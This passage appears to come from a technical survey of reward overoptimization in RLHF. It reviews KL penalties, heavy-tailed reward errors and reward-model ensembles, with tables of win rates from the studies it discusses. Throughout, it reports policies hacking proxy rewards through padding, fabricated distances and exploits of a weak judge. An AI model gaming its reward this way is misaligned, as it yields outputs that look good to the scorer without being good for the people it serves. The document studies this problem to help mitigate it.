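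PPO's clipping does not reliably replace a KL penalty. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty kept drifting and eventually overoptimized, even with a clipping range as narrow as 0.0001. With a well-tuned KL penalty, drift grew slowly, but the result was sensitive to the penalty's coefficient, β.

### Newer tests disagree

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and labeled the training data for a 14-billion-parameter proxy judge. The proxy then scored the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy during training with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The policy was trained with β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and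 0.1, and all five resulting policies hacked the reward in a similar way. These penalties therefore failed to prevent overoptimization, but the experiment doesn't show exactly where the frontier lies, because it compared policies at different values of β rather than at equal drift.

The best evidence for the penalty comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the comparisons and to judge the final policies. Every run could stop early, at its highest win rate during training. The table gives the final win rates against reference answers.

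| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | Tuned KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The unpenalized runs fell 4 to 9 points short of the penalized ones, whereas they should have matched if the penalty did nothing beyond early stopping. Tuning could explain part of the gap, since the search over β gave the penalized runs several attempts. The runs also weren't compared at equal drift. But a consistent gap at three sizes is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' result as a general rule.

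A second experiment suggests why the two results could both be right. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the gold standard, and regularly reset the reference policy to the current policy. Each round of exact optimization multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), so *i* rounds multiply it by exp(i × reward/β). A single run with a KL coefficient of β/i has the same solution. In training, however, the policy with resets earned more gold reward at a given drift than policies with any fixed β they tried. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

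The path a policy takes during training can therefore move the frontier, even when the objective's exact solution stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter solutions, where small changes to the policy barely alter its reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. They got even better results on AlpacaFarm, reaching 59.2% with the largest model, by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient.

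Monteiro Paes and colleagues used only samples from the base model to estimate the highest reward any policy could reach at each level of drift from that model. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive hyperparameter search. The study measured the same reward that the policies were optimizing, so it provides no direct evidence about gold reward. But there is no reason to expect training methods this far from the optimum to follow the same curve of reward against drift, and the overlap that Gao and colleagues found may have depended on their settings.

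### When a tiny drift is enough

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still earn a much higher average proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *t* grows. The paper treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. If the error causes the heavy tail and the gold reward is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy.

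The trick is to give extremely overrated responses very rarely. Suppose a policy gives responses with an error above *t* in a share 10/*t* of its answers. They add at least 10 points to the average proxy reward. If their gold reward is only average, the policy's gold reward stays where it was. The drift depends on how rare such responses were to begin with. If their share rises from *q* to *p* and everything else keeps its relative probability, the drift is

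$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The table compares three reference policies. The chance of an error above *t* is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) in one and e⁻ᵗ in another, and errors in the third follow a standard normal distribution.

| Error above | Share of answers | Drift, 1/t³ tail | Drift, e⁻ᵗ tail | Drift, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
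| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the same 10 points falls toward zero as the exploit becomes more extreme. With the exponential tail it levels off near 10 nats, and with the normal tail it grows without bound. A penalty that grows faster with the probability ratio, such as one based on chi-squared divergence, assigns a large penalty to the heavy-tailed policies in this table.

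The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and drift would more likely grow together under a fixed β. They worry more about developers who adjust β to hold drift at a target, as some early RLHF systems did. Once drift reaches the target, the policy can still raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more severe, but to stay at the target it has to exploit less often or let the quality of its answers fall. Kwa and colleagues argue that when the proxy reward is already high, letting quality fall yields much more reward than exploiting less often.

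Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous, because a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy then allows only a bounded gain in proxy reward, and that gain approaches zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, then a weaker penalty is better, since the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

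Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence failed. They give an example in which the gold reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the gold reward lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but a proxy reward above 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error, because a gold reward above 6 occurs about once in a billion responses. The average gold reward stays below about 1 however strictly one selects on the proxy. A real reward model can do worse than this if it overrates features that people dislike.

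Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they searched adversarially for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

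For comparison, if a policy keeps only the top-scoring fraction of its responses, its KL divergence from the original policy is minus the natural logarithm of that fraction, according to a formula from OpenAI. Keeping only the best one in about 630,000 ordinary Llama responses would produce the same 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the reward far more.

The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed total score suggests, but doesn't prove, a light-tailed error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore more a warning about reward signals that developers might use later, such as trading profits, than an explanation of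 the overoptimization seen so far.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the reward models

The KL penalty takes little compute because it uses the reference policy's probabilities for text the policy has already written. It needs no additional reward models and no estimate of how wrong the reward might be. It also works on errors that no ensemble can detect.

Suppose the reference policy produces some exploit with probability *q*, and the optimized policy produces it with probability *p*. The drift is at least as large as the two-part formula above. Its terms p log p + (1−p) log(1−p) can't be lower than −log 2, and −(1−p) log(1−q) can't be negative, so

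$$p \le \frac{\text{drift} + \log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

If a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 1 nat, an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million answers can appear in at most 12% of the policy's answers. This limit holds even if every reward model gives the exploit a perfect score, whereas ensembles and uncertainty penalties don't guarantee any such limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL limit rises. At 10 nats, the same exploit could make up 77% of answers. The guarantee is nearly useless against a common fault such as padding. If a fifth of the reference policy's answers are padded, a policy can pad every answer with a KL divergence of only log 5, or 1.6 nats. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more generally that training under a KL limit still maximizes the same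 flawed proxy, but over a smaller set of policies.

How much a KL penalty helps depends on how exploitable the reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies on grade-school math problems with a small language model as the judge. Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy ended at 1.9%, compared with 55.5% under a KL penalty. Accuracy peaked early in the unregularized training, so stopping sooner would have closed some of the gap. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and a penalty that strong reduced the reward somewhat.

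When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that checks the answer, the KL penalty made little difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for long mathematical reasoning, also uses a rule-based reward and omits the KL penalty.

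## Five reward models with synthetic preferences: the 2023 Cambridge study

A developer can use a KL penalty and an ensemble together. Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger, three of them at the University of Cambridge, tested this combination in 2023 and presented the results at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and trained policies under several strengths of KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization with a pessimistic ensemble, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

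### How they built the experiment

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The proxy reward models came from the same family and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the results use the 44-million-parameter models. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences.

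After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and Coste and colleagues labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time, the researchers made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped.

Each ensemble had five members, all trained for five epochs on the whole dataset with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which set the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the comparisons. These are finetune ensembles, because their members share one pretrained model and diverge only during fine-tuning.

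Even that small difference was enough that some members led to overoptimization under best-of-n sampling and others didn't. Their losses on held-out comparisons didn't predict which would. In one set of five, the member with the highest loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trains a single reward model can't use held-out loss, the standard measure, to tell whether its seed will cause this problem. The study's "single reward model" results are averages over the five members, so an ensemble that beats them is better than a typical member but not necessarily the best one.

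### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n gives the cleaner comparison between rules, because every rule that picks one response out of 12,500 sits at about 8.4 nats.

At that point, with 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% above the single-model average without label noise and up to about 75% above it with noise. Coste and colleagues give the figure as "up to 70%" in their abstract. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization in either condition, but the mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

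These percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every gold score would change them. The table gives win rates, which don't have this problem. Each win rate is the share of prompts on which a rule's response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice, averaged over the five models.

| Best-of-n, n = 12,500 | Mean | Worst-case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
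| 44M, no noise | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 44M, 25% noise | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 7M, 25% noise | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 1.3B, 25% noise | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |

Most of the gain comes from using five models, and pessimism adds little. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, pessimism adds half a point, so overoptimization can't have lowered the mean rule's score much by a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With the largest reward models, the worst-case rule does slightly worse than the mean. The largest models also gain the most from ensembling, perhaps because a larger model memorizes more of the flipped labels in five epochs.

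The noise-free rows provide little evidence about overoptimization. Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe in best-of-n at the values of *n* they could feasibly run, and used label noise partly to make it easier to observe. Without noise, the ensemble's advantage probably comes from generally more accurate scores.

### PPO, and 0.01 against 0.2

Pessimism made more difference with PPO, which can move the policy much further. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized policies had higher gold reward than the others after 3,000 training steps, but they still overoptimized to some extent. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped this without notably reducing gold reward. In a 10,000-step run with noisy labels and the same β, the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable.

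For a single reward model trained on noisy labels, only β = 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, but it also markedly lowered the policy's final gold reward. At every β Coste and colleagues tried, the pessimistic rules matched or beat the single-model average, and their lead was largest when β was small.

The KL objective suggests why such a small coefficient could be enough. Drifting further from the initial policy improves the objective as long as each additional nat of KL divergence adds more than β to the reward. If a single reward model has an exploitable error, drifting toward it keeps raising the reward, and β has to exceed the rate of increase per nat to stop the drift. Once an ensemble rule has removed the exploit, the reward flattens when real improvements run out, and a very small β will stop the policy there.

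A KL penalty with β = 0.01 does almost nothing against an exploit that still scores well under the ensemble. With exact optimization, a 1-point reward advantage would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, compared with e⁵ at β = 0.2. The combination therefore relies on the ensemble for nearly all of its protection, and on PPO not finding an exploit that all five reward models share.

The twentyfold ratio also overstates the practical difference, because it compares the penalties needed to eliminate overoptimization rather than those that give the most gold reward. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the β that gave each method its best final gold reward. With noisy labels, the best β was 0.1 for the mean rule and 0.01 for every other method, including the single reward model. A developer who cared only about the result after 3,000 steps would have used 0.01 with a single model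 and accepted some overoptimization.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. If a worst-case score rises more slowly during training than a single model's score, the same β restrains the policy more. This probably accounts for only a small part of a twentyfold gap, but it means the two coefficients aren't quite comparable.

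The final PPO policies trained with ensembles had win rates of about 60% in most cases. The rows for the 44-million-parameter reward models use the tuned values of β.

| PPO | Mean | Worst-case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, no noise | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44M, 25% noise | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 7M, 25% noise | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B, 25% noise | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

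Pessimism adds 6 to 8 percentage points to the mean rule's win rate for the smallest and largest reward models, but only 1 to 3 points at 44 million parameters. The win rates vary by about 3 points depending on which single model is the opponent. The mean ensemble of 7-million-parameter models does no better than its members.

### What the PPO comparison leaves out

The bar charts behind many of these claims compare policies after a fixed number of steps, not at equal drift, so the result for an unrestrained single-model run includes its whole decline. If Gao and colleagues were right that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, the fair comparison is between the ensemble and the single model's peak. But developers can't see the gold reward in practice and don't know when to stop, so a method whose gold reward stays level for 10,000 steps is valuable to them even if its peak is no higher.

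Coste and colleagues did plot gold reward against drift, but their PPO drift axis needs care. The plain average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is noisy and can come out negative in a finite sample, so they used the average of half its square. The two agree when the policies are close. Further out they separate, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. If the formula applies to whole responses, as written, then

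$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\tfrac12\Big(\log\tfrac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$$

and a reading of 150, where they cut off most of their plots, means at most √300, or about 17 nats. This conversion fails if they squared the ratio for each token and then added up the results. In either case, the axis allows rough comparisons among their PPO runs but not with the 8.4 nats of best-of-n, as they also warn.

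The study also used few runs. The main PPO curves average three seeds. Coste and colleagues saw little variation between those and used one seed for the other PPO plots, including those that vary β, λ and ensemble size. Repeating PPO also doesn't show how much the result would change with a different set of five reward models.

### Disagreement, ensemble size and λ

To see whether the policies were exploiting individual reward models, Coste and colleagues tracked the variance among the five models' scores during PPO. With clean labels, the variance began low and nearly tripled under the mean rule, but rose only a little under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it began much higher, then grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean rule and by about 20% under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

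The rise in disagreement under the mean rule is what one would expect if the policy seeks out responses that one or two members overrate. The small rise under the penalty is weaker evidence, because that policy was trained to keep disagreement low. It could have learned to write better responses or to find ones that all five members misjudge in the same way. The gold reward supports the first explanation here, but a developer without a gold model would need reward models that weren't used in training to tell the two apart.

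Ensembles of four reward models generally did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while ensembles of four and five usually did about equally well. In theory, the gains should shrink gradually, because averaging independent errors leaves a third of their variance with three members, a quarter with four and a fifth with five. With so few runs, some of the jump from three to four may come from the particular reward model that was added.

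Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, although 0.5 was best for best-of-n sampling. This makes sense if ensemble members disagree far more on exploits than on ordinary answers, because once λ is high enough to block exploits of one member, raising it further changes little. In the earlier worked example with β = 1, doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 cuts exploit A's share from 0.75% to 0.07% and lowers the honest answer's reward by only 0.005.

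The ensembles' advantage also held with 35% label noise and across the reward model and dataset sizes that Coste and colleagues tried. They conclude that a developer can combine an ensemble with a larger reward model or more data and benefit from both.

### Why real training may be harder

Ensembles handle random label flips unusually well, because the flips affect obvious cases as often as close ones and contain no pattern for a reward model to learn. Human annotators make more mistakes on close calls, and they can share a habit, such as preferring longer answers, that every member of the ensemble will pick up. All five members trained on the same flipped labels, so averaging could remove the differences in how they fitted the flips but not the flips themselves.

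A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, gives the size of this effect. If each of *k* members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

With independent errors, five members cut the variance by 80%. If the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.5, five members cut it by 40%, and adding more can never cut it by more than half. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for policies: with k unbiased, independently drawn proxies, the gold reward approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/√k, but mistakes the proxies share remain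 however many are used.

The gold model also limits the study, because flaws it misses can't count as overoptimization. Coste and colleagues published sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long, repetitive paragraph that kept calling the airport "a major hub". Coste and colleagues judged the pessimistic policies' answers to be strong, and they do read better. But the worst-case policy placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the variance-penalized policy placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the variance-penalized policy used the phrase "quickly and easily" four times in one paragraph. Two prompts can't show how common such faults are, but five small reward models with the same pretraining could all miss invented facts and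 padding.

The reward models may also have had an easier task than usual. AlpacaFarm has 52,000 instructions and reserves 20,000 of them for algorithms such as PPO. The reward models were trained on 46,000 instructions, which must include at least 14,000 of those 20,000. If PPO used the reserved instructions, most of the responses that the reward models scored during PPO were to instructions from their own training data.

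### Later tests of the same setup

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment with OPT, another family of open models. The policy and the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. Under ordinary PPO, gold reward rose and then fell. An ensemble that took the lowest of three scores did better on average over three seeds. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they read the Cambridge study as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth. That study had reported a gap between three and four.

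Results with larger reward models were less favorable to ensembles. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tested three-member ensembles built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. It found that ensembles made best-of-n more robust, especially when they used the lowest score among their members. A single reward model did better still when its training also included a text-generation loss, which keeps its internal features closer to those of the original language model. With 25% label noise, most methods overoptimized more severely. *InfoRM* (2024) likewise found that noise made an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model much less stable.

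Other comparisons have found that a newer method outperforms the ensemble. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), which Coste co-wrote, reports better best-of-n results from a single model's uncertainty estimate than from ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the worst-case rule still allowed overoptimization on AlpacaFarm. Each paper proposes the method that wins, so its authors may have tuned the ensembles less carefully. The results are still evidence against the claim that the worst-case rule reliably ends overoptimization.

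Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep collecting labels and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model and eight random seeds for nearly every method. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the answers, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and β was only 0.0001.

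Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one alone. Training one reward model on the data from every round worked best. When Wolf and colleagues replaced their 70-million-parameter Pythia reward models with 160-million-parameter ones, the mean and worst-case rules improved the most and nearly matched training on all the data by the fourth round. Some overoptimization remained with every method.

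This isn't a direct test of the five-seed ensemble, because the members were trained on different data. A first-round reward model was never trained on the kind of response that the fourth-round policy writes, yet under the worst-case rule its score still decides the result whenever it is the lowest. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can pay for new labels should usually use them to improve one reward model before building an ensemble from old ones.

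Two papers from 2026 tried judges from different model families, whose errors should overlap less than those of reward models trained from five seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward was the average verdict of four language models, one of which was the policy itself. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but training still collapsed in the same way. The experiment only averaged the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a more pessimistic rule would have helped.

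Afrin and Shihab compared the combining rules using best-of-32 on 120 grade-school math problems whose answers a program could check. With five judges, the mean rule chose a correct answer on 12 problems, the two pessimistic rules (the minimum and an uncertainty penalty) on 13 each, and the best single judge on 9. The full ensemble beat a single judge by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the five judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The policy was weak and produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on only 41% of the problems. Best-of-32 also amounts to just 2.5 nats of drift, far less optimization than in the PPO runs where pessimism had helped most.

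## Ensembles trained on human preferences, and the exploits that survived them

The members of the Cambridge ensembles all started from one pretrained model, and a larger network supplied their labels. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023, revised 2024), Eisenstein and colleagues, mostly at Google, instead pretrained several language models from scratch and trained them as reward models on human labels. They also examined what the optimized policies wrote. Ensembles produced better policies than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But some exploits inflated the ensemble's rewards as much as those of its individual members.

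### An early negative result

Earlier work had already given a reason to suspect shared pretraining. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to use disagreement among ensemble members to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, since a label should help most where the reward model is likely to be wrong. They built their ensembles from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Every member started from the same pretrained network with a new scoring layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, each given double weight.

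The algorithm chose one comparison to label from each random batch of 16, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison that the ensemble members disagreed on most did not significantly improve accuracy over choosing at random.

To check whether the disagreement itself was at fault, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. An ensemble's disagreement about a comparison only weakly predicted its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found, which explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so a summary with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time.

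Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members close to one another. They suggested pretraining several models instead. Members with the same pretraining can still disagree a lot, as Banerjee and colleagues found with ten scoring layers on one model, but large disagreement doesn't necessarily track error. Gleave and Irving tested only summarization and never trained a policy against their ensembles, so their correlations describe ordinary summaries, not those from a policy optimized against the ensemble.

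### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the version of the experiment that takes more compute. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model family Google introduced in 2019, from different random seeds at each of three sizes: base (about 220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They then fine-tuned each copy with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A pretrain ensemble has one member from each of the five pretrained models, while all five members of a finetune ensemble come from the same one. Pretraining stopped before covering the whole corpus, so the five copies were also trained on different text from it.

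The study covered three tasks. TL;DR is the Reddit summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues. Helpfulness uses human comparisons that Anthropic collected between a chat assistant's answers. XSum/NLI involves writing one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and its reward model estimates whether the article supports the summary, a task called natural language inference (NLI).

Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL (about 11 billion parameters) to provide the gold reward, using the same data as the proxies. This evaluator is more accurate than the proxies but could have learned the same errors from that data. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, to pick the better of two responses without training it on the preference data. Because PaLM 2 was expensive to run, they used it only to judge policies optimized against the XL reward models.

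### Similar accuracy, different choices

Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often chose different responses as the best of many. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many reward models can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same summary out of 64 on TL;DR. Two models choosing at random would agree 1.6% of the time.

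| Reward model size | Same pretrained model | Different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| Large | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| XL | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Changing the pretraining seed had a much larger effect than changing only the fine-tuning seed. The gap narrowed at XL size because models with the same pretraining agreed less often. On Helpfulness, with 32 candidates, the gap also shrank as the models grew, from 23 percentage points to 12. Larger models may therefore need separate pretraining somewhat less, although two tasks and three sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

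When reward models pick different responses, the difference matters only if some of the picks are worse. With XL models on TL;DR, the best of 64 summaries scored 2.21 points above a random one according to the reward model that picked it. The gain was 1.96 points (89% as much) when scored by other reward models from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points (76%) when scored by those from different pretrained models. In a 2023 workshop version, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues described best-of-n as "semi-adversarial" because it favors responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

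The share of the gain that carried over from one model to another hardly depended on *n*. Between models with different pretraining, it was 76% for both the best of two responses and the best of 64. Simple selection on noise produces this pattern. These results show no sign that the models' agreement weakened up to 64 responses, or about 3.2 nats.

Pretraining also affects much newer reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with identical data and settings. They then used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model favored words about individual achievement more than the Gemma-based one did, and the Gemma-based model favored words about relationships. The difference shrank only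 during the first third of training.

In these experiments, it took around 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. The difference was still large in a pair of reward models that another group had trained on over 630,000 comparisons, using a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text. TL;DR has about 93,000 training comparisons, so lasting effects of pretraining are unsurprising there. However, Christian and colleagues studied values rather than exploits, and a Llama model and a Gemma model that differ on love and freedom might still both overrate padding.

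### The best-of-n gain is mostly averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the T5-XXL evaluator preferred the chosen response to one from the reference policy. A single XL reward model reached 85.3% on TL;DR (best of 64) and 77.9% on Helpfulness (best of 32). Ensembles of XL models did better under every combining rule.

| XL ensemble | Mean | Mean − one standard deviation | Median | Lowest score |
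|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, finetune | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| TL;DR, pretrain | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Helpfulness, finetune | 80.5% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| Helpfulness, pretrain | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

On TL;DR, averaging the scores of a pretrain ensemble cut the loss rate by about a third, from 14.7% with a single reward model to 10.0%. Subtracting a standard deviation from the average lost half a percentage point on TL;DR and about half of the improvement on Helpfulness, and taking the lowest score lost more. These pessimistic methods helped only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR, and only a little. At base size, subtracting a standard deviation raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

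Noise alone would produce roughly this ranking of the rules. Suppose five members give a response its correct score plus independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1. The variance is then 0.20 for the mean of the five, 0.29 for the median, about 0.3 for the mean minus one standard deviation, and 0.45 for the lowest score. When no member is wildly wrong, the mean is the most precise of the four, and the lowest score discards the most information.

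The numbers on carry-over allow a stricter check. Divide the variance in an XL model's TL;DR scores into a part common to all reward models for the task (76%), a part shared by models with the same pretraining (13%), and a part specific to one model (11%). A finetune ensemble averages away only the last part, so its mean score has variance 0.76 + 0.13 + 0.11/5 ≈ 0.91. A pretrain ensemble averages away both of the other parts and has variance 0.76 + 0.24/5 ≈ 0.81. For normally distributed scores, best-of-n raises the common part in proportion to its correlation with the score used for selection:

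$$\text{single: } \sqrt{0.76} = 0.87 \qquad \text{finetune: } \sqrt{\tfrac{0.76}{0.91}} = 0.91 \qquad \text{pretrain: } \sqrt{\tfrac{0.76}{0.81}} = 0.97$$

If averaging alone explained the gains, the finetune ensemble should achieve about 43% of the pretrain ensemble's improvement over a single model. It achieved 45%, measured by the T5-XXL evaluator's reward. The same calculation for the other sizes and for Helpfulness predicts shares from 25% to 56%, each within 6 percentage points of the measured share. The calculation includes no effect of pessimism and no fitted constants.

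Afrin and Shihab likewise found no rule for combining scores that clearly beat the plain mean in their best-of-32 test with five judges. But best-of-n at these sizes is fairly weak optimization, so it produces few badly overrated responses for a pessimistic rule to reject.

PaLM 2's judgments supported the main ranking. Ensembles did significantly better than single reward models on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble did significantly better than the finetune ensemble on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not statistically significant.

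### PPO and the reward-KL frontier

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies to convergence with PPO, using a different KL coefficient β for each run. The table shows the T5-XXL evaluator's average reward on Helpfulness when the ensembles used the mean rule. They did not report β = 0.01 for the base models.

| β | Single, base | Finetune, base | Pretrain, base | Single, XL | Finetune, XL | Pretrain, XL |
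|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | | | | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With a strong KL penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters, because the policy can't drift far enough to exploit any of them. Differences appear as the penalty weakens. At base size, the single model did best at a penalty weight of β = 0.1, and the pretrain ensemble did best at 0.05. When β fell to 0.025, every policy got worse, but the pretrain ensemble's policy declined much less. At XL size, the single model's reward peaked at 0.025, while both ensembles were still improving at 0.01.

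Policies with the same β can drift by different amounts, so the table alone doesn't show a better tradeoff between reward and drift. Eisenstein and colleagues also plotted reward against drift, and pretrain ensembles had a better tradeoff than finetune ensembles and single models on both TL;DR and Helpfulness. When PaLM 2 judged the outputs, policies trained with pretrain ensembles had equal or better win rates at lower drift, most clearly on Helpfulness.

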